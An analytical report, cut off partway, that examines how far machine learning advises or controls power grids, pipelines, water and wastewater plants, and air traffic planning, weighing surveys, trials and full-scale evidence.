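The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, has built an assistant called aLLarMa that uses a language model to answer plain-English questions about alarms. An operator can ask it to find "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly. According to EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), the design keeps operational data separate from the language model and has guardrails that "eliminate hallucinations". That is a strong claim for an early-stage public demonstration of one substation. EPRI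 has since added basic suggested actions. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar tool from a US national laboratory, SEA-IT, which runs an AI model on local computers.

Both tools only advise operators, but a triage model that ranked the one important alarm too low could mislead them, much as FirstEnergy's alarm screen did when it went silent in 2003.

Contingency analysis has a different problem, which is the number of cases. A grid with 5,000 lines, transformers and generators has 5,000 possible single failures, but the number of pairs is

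$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 4{,}999}{2} \approx 12.5\ \text{million}.$$

If each case takes a tenth of a second, one processor needs two weeks to check them all. A learned model could rank the pairs and pass the worst 1 per cent to the full calculation, which would then take about three and a half hours, or minutes on many processors. But if 1,000 pairs are dangerous and the model catches 99 per cent of them, the other ten never reach the full calculation, and nobody knows which they are. This is riskier than using a learned starting point for a dispatch solver, because that solver still checks every limit. In 2024 ISON still listed rapid contingency analysis only as a potential use of AI, along with topology optimisation.

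Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, have tested a neural network called ACAT that recommends how to respond to a contingency. Operators currently decide this using set procedures and their own experience. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT on a simulated grid. They measured how long the user took, how many changes the user made and how far the grid remained outside its limits, and used variation in heartbeat as a sign of mental effort. The pilot study had one participant, so it could reveal a confusing screen but couldn't establish whether the advice makes operators better at their jobs.

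Stability assessment asks whether generators will stay in step after a fault. For one generator the basic equation is

$$\frac{2H}{\omega_0}\frac{d^2\delta}{dt^2} = P_m - P_e,$$

where $\delta$ is the rotor's angle relative to the rest of the grid, $H$ measures its inertia, $\omega_0$ is its normal speed, $P_m$ is the power from the turbine and $P_e$ the power the generator delivers. A nearby fault cuts $P_e$ while the turbine keeps pushing, so the rotor speeds up. If the relays clear the fault too late, the rotor has moved too far to get back in step. Software has to solve this for every generator, in tiny time steps, for each fault it considers. A model trained on thousands of finished simulations can estimate the answer almost instantly, though it inherits any mistakes in the simulator and may do badly once the grid changes.

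Anomaly detection works on a longer timescale. Southern California Edison's AWARE monitors electrical waveforms for subtle distortions that may indicate equipment under stress. T&D World (2025) describes such tools as "moving closer to pre-fault detection". A protective relay acts only after a fault occurs, whereas a useful anomaly alert would give a crew time to inspect the equipment beforehand. False alarms waste crew time, so the share of alerts that identify real defects matters as much as the number of defects found.

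Outage prediction combines weather forecasts with records of past damage, and often with data on trees and equipment, to estimate where a storm will cut power. Utilities can then send crews and spare parts there beforehand, so a wrong prediction slows repairs but doesn't itself cut power. New York's regulators named outage modelling among the growing uses of AI when they ordered utilities to report on the technology, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

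Australia's grid operator has given a learned model a more direct role. Its Forecast Uncertainty Measure estimates how wrong the forecasts could be, given the weather, the time and other conditions. ISON reports that this estimate overrides the traditional reserve rule, which covers the loss of two large pieces of equipment, when the model finds more uncertainty than the rule allows for. In effect,

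$$R = \max(R_{\text{rule}},\, R_{\text{model}}).$$

The model's uncertainty estimate appears to be an automatic input whose errors have limited effects. Customers pay for extra reserve if the estimate is too high, but the grid still has the reserve that the old rule required if it is too low.

### What surveys show

The most useful baseline is a survey NERC published in November 2024. Of its 47 respondents, 38 per cent (about 18) used machine learning to predict future events. Respondents also scored possible uses from 0 (will not use) to 5 (in production). Load forecasting averaged 2.83, renewable forecasting 2.20 and producing switching orders 1.08. No respondent had taken machine learning for switching orders beyond testing.

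The averages don't show how the responses were spread. An average of 2.83 could mean that 57 per cent of respondents had a model in production and the rest would never use one, or that all of them were somewhere in between. The result for switching is clearer because it includes the maximum score, at least among the organisations that replied.

An international survey gives similar results for an earlier date. CIGRE, an association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on ML in grid operation in 2022. According to CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, the group surveyed 109 people from 26 countries between late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of them from system operators. It then examined renewable forecasting, stability assessment, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management in detail, choosing them for their maturity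 and the industry's interest. Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, give percentages from what appears to be the same survey:

| Use of ML | Already in use | Medium or high priority |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand and distributed energy | 48% | 48% |
| Risk assessment | 9% | 65% |
| Grid monitoring | 8% | 65% |
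| Simulation | 7% | 57% |
| Market management | 7% | 57% |
| Operations processes | 6% | 60% |
| Reporting assistance | 6% | 49% |
| Unplanned emergencies | 5% | 60% |

Only about half of these respondents worked for system operators or utilities, and the rest were vendors and academics, so the 5 per cent figure for emergencies doesn't mean that one control room in twenty uses ML in a crisis. But the mix of respondents can't explain such a large gap between forecasting and all other uses. Half the respondents also reported isolated prototypes in different departments with no common plan, which may be why so many high priorities hadn't become products.

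Nobody seems to have repeated NERC's questions since 2024, so it's hard to say how much has changed. The closest successor is an April 2025 survey of only seven utilities and five manufacturers, used in *Understanding AI Adoption in the Power Industry* (Lee and Hernandez-Mejia, 2026). It covered skills and barriers such as incomplete SCADA data and old systems that are difficult to connect. The paper's headline figure of 40 per cent "AI penetration" in operations and maintenance comes from a separate analysis of research trends. It appears to be a share of published papers, so it probably isn't comparable with NERC's results.

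Lee and Hernandez-Mejia best document the growth of AI outside the control room. They count Pacific Gas & Electric, which carried out more than 300,000 inspections in 2024, among the utilities that have adopted computer vision to find damaged equipment. For real-time operations, the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is still funding the development of AI tools to support operators, Larson (2026) reported in July in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

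### Reinforcement learning on the grid

The research that comes closest to an AI grid operator uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. The best-known test of this approach is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. A program runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It can switch lines, change generators' output, and rearrange connections inside substations to steer power away from overloaded lines. A blackout ends the run. In one track of the 2020 contest, an opponent also disconnected lines. In a 2021 version, programs were supposed to warn an imaginary human operator before they ran into problems.

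A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks in 2020. Its neural network proposed a short list of actions, and the program tested them in a simulator before choosing one. The contests showed that learned programs can keep a simulated grid running through difficult weeks. In a real control room, they would also have to handle faulty measurements, maintenance crews, neighbouring operators, and equipment that doesn't match its database entry.

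Rearranging substations costs almost nothing compared with paying power plants to change their output, but finding the best arrangement is a very large search problem. A substation with six connections and two busbars (the conductors that join lines together) has 2⁶ = 64 arrangements, or 32 after removing mirror images. Ten such substations have 32¹⁰ combined arrangements, about a million billion. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) therefore considers real-time optimisation impractical for operators and suggests finding a small set of good arrangements beforehand.

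Reinforcement learning has trouble here too. Programs often learn to do nothing because the normal arrangement is usually fine and better ones are rare, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). The same paper describes GridOptions, a tool that the Dutch operator TenneT uses to suggest arrangements. Simple changes could cut line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent, but the tool covers only eight substations and is fast enough only for day-ahead planning.

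The newer European trials mostly avoid learned models. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that alters candidate grid arrangements and keeps the best of each kind, evaluating tens of thousands on graphics processors. Planners at two transmission operators are testing it. The four German transmission operators took part in the project behind *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026), which uses mathematical optimisation. The motive is the cost of managing congestion, which was €2.9 billion in Germany in 2024. Both projects use classical methods intended for planning, so neither is an example of AI running the grid.

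Emergency control has much less time. PNNL's HADREC project trained neural networks to decide how much load to shed, and where, when voltage stays low after a fault. In simplified form, the program's score at each step is

$$r = -a\sum_i \max(0,\,V_i^{\min} - V_i) - b\,P_{\text{shed}},$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage at location $i$, $V_i^{\min}$ its lowest acceptable value, $P_{\text{shed}}$ the load cut off, and $a$ and $b$ weights that engineers choose. The program loses points for low voltage and for disconnecting customers, so it gradually finds a compromise. The laboratory reported good results against conventional relay schemes, but on simulated test networks. The score also shows how narrow such a controller can be. In Spain in April 2025 the voltage was too high, and a program trained on this formula would have had no reason to act.

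China has the trial closest to live control. Researchers working with State Grid's subsidiary in Jiangsu province reported in 2020 that they had installed a reinforcement-learning prototype in its control centre. The prototype exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes and calculated ways to correct voltages and reduce losses. However, the published results came from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. They support the claim that the prototype received live data and made useful recommendations, but they don't show that it operated equipment.

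### Automatic fault isolation

Local distribution networks already have software that switches equipment within seconds or minutes of a fault, without human approval. Engineers call it fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR).

A feeder, the line that carries power from a substation through a neighbourhood, might have four sections of 500 customers each. If a tree brings down the wire in the second section, the breaker at the substation opens and all 2,000 customers lose power. The switches along the line report whether they detected the surge of fault current. The first switch did but the second didn't, so the fault must lie between them. The software opens both switches, then closes the substation breaker to restore the first section. If a neighbouring feeder has enough spare capacity, the software also closes a normally open switch at the far end to supply sections three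 and four, which are undamaged but cut off.

Suppose the repair takes two hours. Without FLISR, 2,000 customers lose power for 120 minutes, a total of 240,000 customer-minutes. With FLISR, only 500 customers wait for the repair, and the total falls to about 60,000. If the neighbouring feeder can supply only one of the two healthy sections, 1,000 customers wait and FLISR saves half of the customer-minutes. That happens to match the US Department of Energy's estimate, cited in T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'*, that FLISR can halve the customer-minutes lost.

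None of this needs a learned model. The location follows from which switches detected the current, and the capacity check is arithmetic or an ordinary power-flow calculation. ML could help by estimating where along a section the wire broke, or by forecasting whether the neighbouring feeder will still have spare capacity at six o'clock. The forecast would feed automatically into a closed loop, so if it underestimated the load, the transfer could overload the second feeder and black out its customers too. Overload protection would still confine the damage to those feeders.

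FLISR isn't universal either. T&D World reports, from a 2026 survey of 141 professionals, that 12 per cent of North American utilities have fully deployed this kind of automation. The figure leaves out partial installations. S&C Electric, which makes grid equipment, commissioned the survey. About half of the utilities named capital cost as the biggest barrier.

There seems to be no independently confirmed public case of a learned model opening or closing grid equipment by itself, but utilities disclose too little to rule out that it has happened, especially on distribution networks. Connecticut's attorney general said in October 2026 that his office knew the state's utilities used AI, but that the extent wasn't public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). He asked the regulator to find out, among other things, how much human oversight each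 system has. In New York, utilities' first reports are due in mid-November.

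## Pipelines, drinking water and wastewater

Some of the strongest evidence that AI runs part of a public utility comes from sewage works. In France, an AI system controls the air supply to tanks where bacteria clean the wastewater, and economists have measured how much electricity it saves. In oil and gas pipelines and drinking-water networks, machine learning mostly produces forecasts and warnings, and much of the published research comes from laboratories and simulators.

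### Finding a leak by subtraction

Pipeline companies commonly look for leaks by mass balance. Meters measure the flow into and out of the line, and software raises an alarm when

$$Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}} - \frac{\Delta V}{\Delta t} > T,$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in the volume stored in the pipe over a time $\Delta t$, and $T$ is a threshold. On a line that carries 1,000 cubic metres an hour, a threshold of 1 per cent is 10 cubic metres an hour. A smaller leak sets off no alarm, though it can spill nearly 240 cubic metres a day.

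Lowering the threshold is hard because the stored volume keeps changing. A pipe 100 kilometres long and half a metre wide holds about 19,600 cubic metres of oil. If the pressure rises by 10 bar, the oil compresses and the pipe holds roughly 13 cubic metres more. If that happens within an hour and the software doesn't allow for it, the alarm will sound even though there is no leak. Averaging over a day cancels random errors and reveals smaller leaks, but the company finds out a day late. Averaging also doesn't correct for a meter that always reads half a per cent high.

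*Pipeline Leak Detection*, from Alaska's environmental regulator (DEC), treats being able to detect a leak of 1 per cent of daily throughput as "an absolute minimum". *Improving Leak Detection System Design, Redundancy and Accuracy* (Shaw, Dutta-Roy and Rose, 2017), a guide written for the US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, gives no equivalent national minimum. It says no single performance level or technology is correct for every pipeline and recommends using several methods together. Periodic inspections and patrols find the smallest leaks, mass balance and similar calculations find medium ones, and simple pressure and flow readings reveal a rupture.

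SEJ's *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems* describes an older study for PHMSA in which control rooms identified only 17 per cent of leaks on hazardous-liquid lines, 16 per cent on gas transmission lines and under 1 per cent on local gas networks. Members of the public were more likely to notice a spill than the companies' own systems were. A leak below the detection threshold may not show on controllers' screens, so these figures don't measure how often controllers ignored alarms.

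Leak statistics also depend on the equipment used to detect leaks. *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways*, which draws on 1,976 US gas incidents from 2010 to 2024, points out that an incident enters PHMSA's database only if somebody detects it and it is serious enough to report. A company that installs a better detector could therefore appear to have become less safe.

### What machine learning adds, and a failed test

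A learned model can use patterns that a single subtraction leaves out. It can learn how pressure normally behaves when a pump starts or a heavier batch of oil arrives, so engineers don't have to set the threshold high enough to cover every such event. It can also learn to recognise a leak by its sound or its effect on pressure. Researchers often report near-perfect accuracy for such models.

*Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) checked one of these results. The study came from the same research programme as the original and used the same apparatus, a six-metre loop of pipe carrying air and water, with two small holes that the researchers could open. Two sensors recorded pressure for 30 seconds at each of 15 combinations of air and water speed. The model had to detect whether no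 hole, one hole or both were open.

The original study trained the model on the first 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, so every flow condition appeared in both parts. Accuracy was 93.3 per cent. Suleiman and colleagues then left one flow condition out of the training data, tested the model on that condition, and repeated this for all 15. Accuracy fell to 59.1 per cent, with false alarms in 34.1 per cent of the no-leak samples and 10.2 per cent of leaks missed. Adding the air and water speeds as inputs raised accuracy only to 62.6 per cent, and other kinds of classifier did not avoid the drop either. On a separate set of sound recordings from a gas pipe, accuracy fell towards chance.

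The 59.1 per cent figure makes the model look slightly worse as an alarm than it was, because it counts confusing one hole with two as an error. With equal numbers of samples in the three classes, the answer to the plain question "is there a leak?" was right in

$$\frac{65.9 + 2 \times 89.8}{3} \approx 82\%$$

of cases. That is still far too low for a control room. A detector that gives one verdict a minute gives 1,440 a day, and with a false-alarm rate of 34.1 per cent about 490 of them would be false. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce more than one false alarm a day on a line that may not leak for years. Engineers could require ten alarms in a row before alerting anyone, but this helps much less if the cause is an unfamiliar flow condition that lasts all afternoon.

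A six-metre laboratory loop doesn't represent a long oil pipeline well, and mixed gas and liquid is an especially difficult case. Some commercial detectors may do far better on a line with one steady product. A buyer would need to see results from operating conditions absent from the training data, but such public field results are hard to find. For now, the measured detection and false-alarm rates support using ML as an extra warning alongside mass balance, not as a replacement for it.

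### Who shuts the line down

The person at the SCADA screen, whom US rules call the controller, usually decides whether to stop a pipeline. The federal regulation *Control room management* (eCFR) requires each company to define in writing the controller's authority to make decisions in normal operation, abnormal conditions and emergencies.

PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), which explains the rules but adds no binding requirements, states that a supervisor may tell a controller exactly what to do only if the supervisor is also a qualified controller. Companies may authorise other people to overrule the controller, but anyone who does so is then in control of the pipeline and responsible for what follows.

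The rules also allow automatic shutdown. PHMSA confirms that controllers remain subject to the rules even where the SCADA system detects abnormal conditions and puts the line in a safe state automatically. The valve rules in the eCFR explicitly allow automatic shut-off valves on hazardous-liquid lines. Their triggers can be simple. A company must normally treat an unexpected pressure loss of more than 10 per cent within 15 minutes as a possible rupture. On most newly built or fully replaced lines at least six inches wide in or near sensitive areas, it must then close the necessary valves within 30 minutes of identifying the rupture. If a crew closes them by hand, that limit includes travel time, even in heavy traffic.

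None of these provisions mentions machine learning. A company could perhaps let a learned detector close a valve, but it would have a good reason to hesitate. Stopping a liquid suddenly raises its pressure by about

$$\Delta p = \rho\, c\, v,$$

where $\rho$ is the liquid's density, $c$ the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and $v$ the speed of the flow. For oil moving at 2 metres per second, with a density of 850 kilograms per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, the rise is 1.7 million pascals, or 17 bar. A valve that closes slowly, after the pumps have stopped, avoids most of this. Even then, a false alarm interrupts deliveries and may take hours to undo.

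Leaving the decision to a person has also failed badly. In July 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. Controllers thought a bubble of vapour in the line had caused the alarms, and they restarted the pumps twice. They learned of the spill about 17 hours after the rupture, when a gas company employee phoned. The US National Transportation Safety Board had already studied pipeline SCADA systems because controllers in several accidents had failed to detect leaks after signs of them appeared on screen. It called for better leak detection, display graphics, alarm management and training, and for less controller fatigue.

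A more sensitive detector wouldn't have helped much at Marshall, since the alarms were already sounding. The controllers needed a reason to believe them. ML could provide one by distinguishing a vapour bubble from a rupture, but a detector with frequent false alarms would make them trust alarms less. The federal rules are a partial check, since they require companies to identify, at least once a month, safety-related points that have generated false alarms.

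### Pumps and compressors

Pumping is one of a pipeline's main running costs. On a flat line where nearly all the effort goes into overcoming friction, the power needed rises roughly with the cube of the flow. Suppose a company pumps at 120 per cent of its average rate for half the day and 80 per cent for the other half. Its energy use becomes

$$\frac{1.2^3 + 0.8^3}{2} = 1.12$$

times that of steady pumping. The variation pays only if power in the fast half of the day is about a third cheaper than in the slow half. An optimiser can handle this trade-off without any learned model, along with the efficiency of each pump and the contracts for delivery.

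Gas pipeline operators have more freedom because compressors can pack extra gas into the pipe overnight for the morning peak. The amount to pack depends on the next day's demand, so a learned demand forecast can feed automatically into compressor scheduling, as it can into power dispatch. A learned model can also replace a slow gas-flow simulation while the optimiser compares thousands of plans.

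It is unclear whether any pipeline company lets a learned model change pump or compressor set-points by itself. There is no confirmed public case comparable to the French sewage works, but the control-room rules don't require companies to report the practice, and a small saving on compressor fuel attracts little publicity. Such a closed loop is technically plausible because station controllers already hold pressure at a set-point and shut the machines down at fixed limits.

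### Water demand and pumping schedules

Drinking-water networks have more room for scheduling because most of them have tanks. An optimiser uses a forecast of the next day's demand to decide when each pump should run, and repeats the calculation as new readings arrive. The schedule has to account for pump wear and water quality as well as electricity costs. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) notes that frequent switching wears out pumps and that tanks need regular water exchange. Keeping every tank full all week would protect against shortages but reduce water quality.

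A bad forecast can raise the town's electricity bill without interrupting its water supply. The town's tank holds 200 cubic metres between its upper and lower limits. If the model predicts that people will use 50 cubic metres an hour this evening, the optimiser leaves the pump off for the four hours when power is expensive. If people water their gardens and use 80 instead, the tank reaches its lower limit after two and a half hours, and the old rule in the cabinet starts the pump while power is still expensive.

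Water utilities have used automatic pump scheduling for about twenty years. Aquadapt, a program from the New Zealand company Derceto, forecasts demand, schedules the pumps and sends commands through SCADA. Its users have included the East Bay Municipal Utility District in California and the Washington Suburban Sanitary Commission in Maryland. Reported savings were roughly 10 per cent of energy costs. Those figures come mainly from the supplier and its customers, and they are little evidence of what machine learning can do, because the scheduling is classical optimisation.

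Research on controlling pumps with machine learning has mostly been done in simulators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) trained a program to choose pump speeds in real time and tested it on two benchmark networks, Anytown and D-Town. It looked only for the best speeds for a given pattern of demand and did not address scheduling. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* supplies a simulator and three years of minute-by-minute records of how human operators ran a real network, so other researchers can train programs to imitate the operators or improve on their decisions.

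Of these projects, *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) comes closest to a working utility. The network has six pump and valve stations, six reservoirs and 18 demand zones. The researchers used operating data at 15-minute intervals from 2019 to 2023 to build a learned simulation of demand and tank levels. They then trained the control program inside that simulation to recommend pump and valve settings for the next 24 hours. The "real world" in the title refers to the network and its data, since the program only gives advice. A controller trained in a learned simulator may also exploit the simulator's errors, for instance by favouring a tank that fills faster in the simulation than in reality.

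### How layered aeration control works

At a typical sewage works, bacteria turn ammonia, which is toxic to fish, into nitrate. The bacteria need oxygen, so blowers force air through the tanks. Aeration commonly uses about half of a plant's energy, and operators have tended to supply more air than needed as a precaution.

The saving is possible because oxygen dissolves faster when the water contains less of it. The rate of transfer is proportional to the gap between the saturation concentration, $C_s$, and the actual concentration, $C$. If $C_s$ is 9 milligrams per litre, lowering $C$ from 2 to 1 widens the gap from 7 to 8, so the same transfer needs about 12.5 per cent less air. If $C$ falls too low, however, the bacteria slow down and ammonia escapes into the river.

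| Layer | What it uses | What it changes | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional oxygen control | Measured oxygen | Air valves and blowers | Seconds to minutes |
| Ammonia-based control | Measured ammonia | Oxygen set-point | Minutes |
| Learned prediction | Forecast load or ammonia | Oxygen set-point, ahead of time | Up to an hour or so ahead |

The lowest layer usually contains a proportional-integral controller, which adjusts airflow according to the current oxygen error and the running total of that error. Ammonia-based control adds a second loop that raises the oxygen set-point when ammonia is high. This loop reacts late if the sensor detects the morning peak only after the sewage has arrived. A model that predicts the peak can raise the set-point beforehand.

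For example, an engineer might let predicted ammonia $\hat{N}$ choose the set-point by the rule

$$C_{\text{set}} = \min\bigl(2.5,\ \max(0.8,\ 1.5 + 0.4(\hat{N} - 2))\bigr),$$

with everything in milligrams per litre. A prediction of 4 gives a set-point of 2.3. If a dirty sensor leads the model to predict 20, the formula inside the limits gives 8.7, but the controller receives only 2.5 and the plant wastes some electricity. The more dangerous error is a prediction near zero while strong sewage is arriving. The tank then gets only 0.8 and too much ammonia may get through, even though the model has stayed within its limits. A second safeguard is therefore useful, such as returning to conventional control whenever measured ammonia exceeds a fixed level.

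Wastewater plants can sometimes make good predictions without much ML, because sewage follows people's daily routines and a simple average of past days is already a good predictor. In one comparison on real-time plant data, a forecast built from the usual daily pattern and a linear correction improved on the existing ammonia signal by up to 32 per cent. A neural network alone improved on it by up to 8 per cent, and a combination of the two approaches by up to 46 per cent.

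### What happened at full scale

The best evidence comes from *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026), a study of a specialised AI aeration controller at French plants run by a large international water company. Plants adopted the controller at different times, and it sometimes went out of service, so the researchers could compare plants and periods with and without it. They estimate that full-time AI control cuts a plant's electricity use by 5.4 per cent, its carbon emissions by 6 per cent and its energy spending by 8.2 per cent.

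This design deals with a problem that weakens most before-and-after claims, which is that a plant may replace its worst blowers in the same year it installs AI. An outage switches off the AI but leaves the new blowers in place, so if electricity use rises during outages, the controller is a much more likely explanation. The comparison would still mislead if outages tended to coincide with storms, broken sensors or other trouble that also affects how much air the plant needs.

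The 5.4 per cent saving is a share of the whole plant's electricity use, so if aeration accounts for half of that use, the controller saves nearly 11 per cent of the part it can influence. Spending fell by more than consumption, which implies that the average price paid per unit fell by about 3 per cent, most likely because some aeration moved to cheaper hours. The estimates assume full-time control, so a plant that ran the AI for only part of the time would save less.

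Other full-scale trials are harder to interpret. *A Review of Computational Modeling in Wastewater Treatment Processes* describes a field test at a municipal plant that serves the equivalent of about 500,000 people. The controller combined a neural network with fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules with gradual boundaries. It predicted nitrogen peaks 30 minutes ahead and adjusted the air supply before they arrived. Results were encouraging for both energy use and effluent quality. Both need to be checked because any controller can save electricity by cleaning the water less.

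Several projects labelled as AI depend heavily on engineers' equations. In *Real scale demonstration of digital twins based aeration control*, software autonomously controlled a full-scale process that removes nitrogen from concentrated wastewater. It had to keep nitrite and ammonium in a suitable ratio for the bacteria in the second step. The controller used ideas from reinforcement learning, but it planned with a mathematical model of the process that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The paper notes that few AI demonstrations have taken place at full-scale plants. *Optimization of denitrification carbon source, nitrification aeration and coagulants dosing*, by Show, Guo and colleagues, describes another full-scale demonstration, which applied machine learning to both chemical dosing and aeration at a municipal plant.

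The wastewater plant in Chico, California, replaced its oxygen control with a commercial system that combines machine learning and model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan several steps ahead. That description comes from the co-owner of an engineering firm, quoted in Wastewater Digest's *Automatic Ammonia Control*. The project also installed 15 valve actuators, 15 oxygen meters, 15 flow meters and three ammonia analysers. A plant with that much new equipment would probably improve under almost any competent controller, so the total saving doesn't show how much the machine learning contributed.

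Comparing different times of year can be just as misleading. *Evaluating model predictive control for aeration system efficiency and reliability* reports on a treatment tank that ran under a new ammonia controller from April to August 2023, though it isn't clear that the controller used ML. Part of the evaluation compared 24 hours under that controller in late July with a day under ordinary oxygen control in late February. Warm water holds less oxygen and makes the bacteria work faster, so summer and winter results would differ even with the same software. The planned second phase was a better test because it would run two tanks side by side for three months, one under each method.

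*Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, a review of plants that filter sewage through membranes, warns against crediting ML with savings from conventional control. In the studies it covers, the validated full-scale savings came from engineers' process models and feedback control, while many of the ML savings were projected from simulations or pilots. Elsewhere, a municipal plant ran a conventional predictive controller for six months and used less energy for aeration while keeping ammonia within its limits. Many plants tune their basic controllers by trial and error, and some of these controllers oscillate or respond slowly. Retuning them may be a cheaper first step than buying an ML model.

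The French study is more convincing than these trials because it covers many plants and uses periods when the AI was interrupted as a comparison. It is good evidence of closed-loop AI control in routine service, with a plausible measured benefit. It doesn't establish that a learned controller beats the best conventional one, since the benefit is measured against how the plants ran before or without the AI.

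### Few utilities, and mostly large ones?

Outside such examples, adoption in the water sector appears to be low. The consultancy Black & Veatch surveyed more than 600 people in the US water industry in 2026. Respondents rated their expertise in data science and AI at an average of 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 5, and in digital twins (computer models that follow a real plant) at 1.69. Seventy per cent said they collected enough data, but only 19 per cent said they used it effectively. Some utilities could still be using AI despite low expertise, because a utility can buy aeration software that contains ML without employing anyone who understands it.

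WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) found AI adoption "almost nonexistent" in a survey of 100 professionals, but the survey covered the upkeep of pipes and equipment rather than control. The American Water Works Association's *State of the Water Industry Report* describes utilities as "cautiously exploring" AI.

*Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, a page by the supplier Xylem, is more enthusiastic, but the figure it cites also suggests that adoption is limited. It reports that the research firm Bluefield documented 107 utility-led AI initiatives across five regions of the world in 2025. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. Bluefield can't have found every project, and some initiatives may be customer chatbots, so the count is neither an upper limit on AI projects nor a measure of how often AI controls water systems.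 The EPA's AI inventory doesn't provide this information either, because it leaves out utilities.

None of these figures separates large utilities from small ones, though ML adoption probably differs widely between them. Roughly nine in ten US community systems serve 10,000 people or fewer, while the larger ones serve about four-fifths of the customers. If every large utility used ML and no small one did, adoption would be around 10 per cent counted by systems and 80 per cent counted by customers. Large utilities have the instruments, data and electricity bills that make an ML project worthwhile, whereas a village with two pumps and a part-time operator has little to optimise. Among Black & Veatch's respondents who hadn't met most of their digital goals, 71 per cent named staffing as a barrier, and this is likely to be a bigger problem where one person does everything. But small plants could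 come to rely on a supplier's automatic controls because they have no expert of their own, and a survey of their expertise would not show this.

### How far a bad decision can travel

Failures spread less easily in water systems than in power grids. Most water systems are local, so a pump failure in one town doesn't change the pressure in another a hundred kilometres away. Tanks often hold enough water for many hours, so staff have time to notice a fault and drive to the pump. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff kept the water flowing by switching to manual operation.

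The same attack exposed the weak point in that argument. The hackers also reached other American utilities' controllers of the same make, many of which still had the default password. No pipes connected these utilities, but they shared a vulnerability because they had bought the same product. A shared learned model would also give them a common vulnerability.

Storage protects against shortage much better than against contamination. If a model stops a pump, a full tank can keep supplying water for a while. If it sets the wrong chemical dose in drinking water, the tank stores the badly treated water and delivers it for hours after someone has corrected the dose. Sewage works can't stop sewage from arriving. A plant can hold back some flow in its tanks and sewers, but in heavy rain that storage may already be full. The harm from poor aeration usually stays in one river, and the plant's bacteria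 recover if the failure is short.

Shutting down a long pipeline leaves the pipe itself safe but can cut off customers across several states. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline stopped its fuel line for several days after criminals attacked its business computers, and drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. US rules help preserve a manual fallback by requiring companies to test their backup SCADA systems, and their communication plan for running the line by hand, at least once each calendar year. The communication test matters because running a line hundreds of kilometres long without working control screens takes people at several stations who can reach each other.

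The most serious failures may be those that spread between these systems and the grid. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts shut down some of the equipment that supplied gas to power plants, which made the electricity shortage worse. Frozen pipes and lost power also reduced water pressure, and more than 14 million people had to boil their water. An aeration model at a sewage works is unlikely to start such a failure, but a gas demand forecast could contribute to one if it resulted in too little gas in the pipes before a cold morning, even if a person approved every compressor start.

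## Air traffic management

Controllers still direct most air traffic by talking to pilots over the radio. Software has long predicted traffic and warned of conflicts, but it seldom issues instructions to aircraft. Machine learning is used mainly in planning, where mistakes usually cause delays. In November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended an AI planning tool to the whole country. Three days later a communications failure stopped nearly all US departures. The evidence points to the installation of a router as the cause, though some people blamed the AI.

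### Three tasks and their older automation

| Task | How far ahead | Who decides | Conventional automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning traffic flow | An hour to several days | Traffic managers | Traffic forecasts, departure slots |
| Keeping aircraft apart | Seconds to about 20 minutes | Controllers | Conflict alerts and probes |
| Avoiding a collision at the last moment | Under a minute | Pilots | TCAS and its successor, ACAS X |

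Flow planning keeps traffic within the capacity of airports and airspace. Suppose an airport expects one arrival a minute for an hour, and fog limits it to one every 90 seconds. The last flight will land 30 minutes late, and the average delay will be about 15 minutes. Traffic managers hold the flights at their departure airports, because waiting on the ground is safer and cheaper than circling in the air. Software can assign the landing slots in schedule order with simple arithmetic.

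Once aircraft are flying, controllers in high-altitude airspace normally keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict alert extends each aircraft's radar track in a straight line. If $\mathbf{r}$ is one aircraft's position relative to the other and $\mathbf{v}$ its relative velocity, the time and distance of their closest approach are

$$t^* = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad d_{\min} = |\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,t^*|.$$

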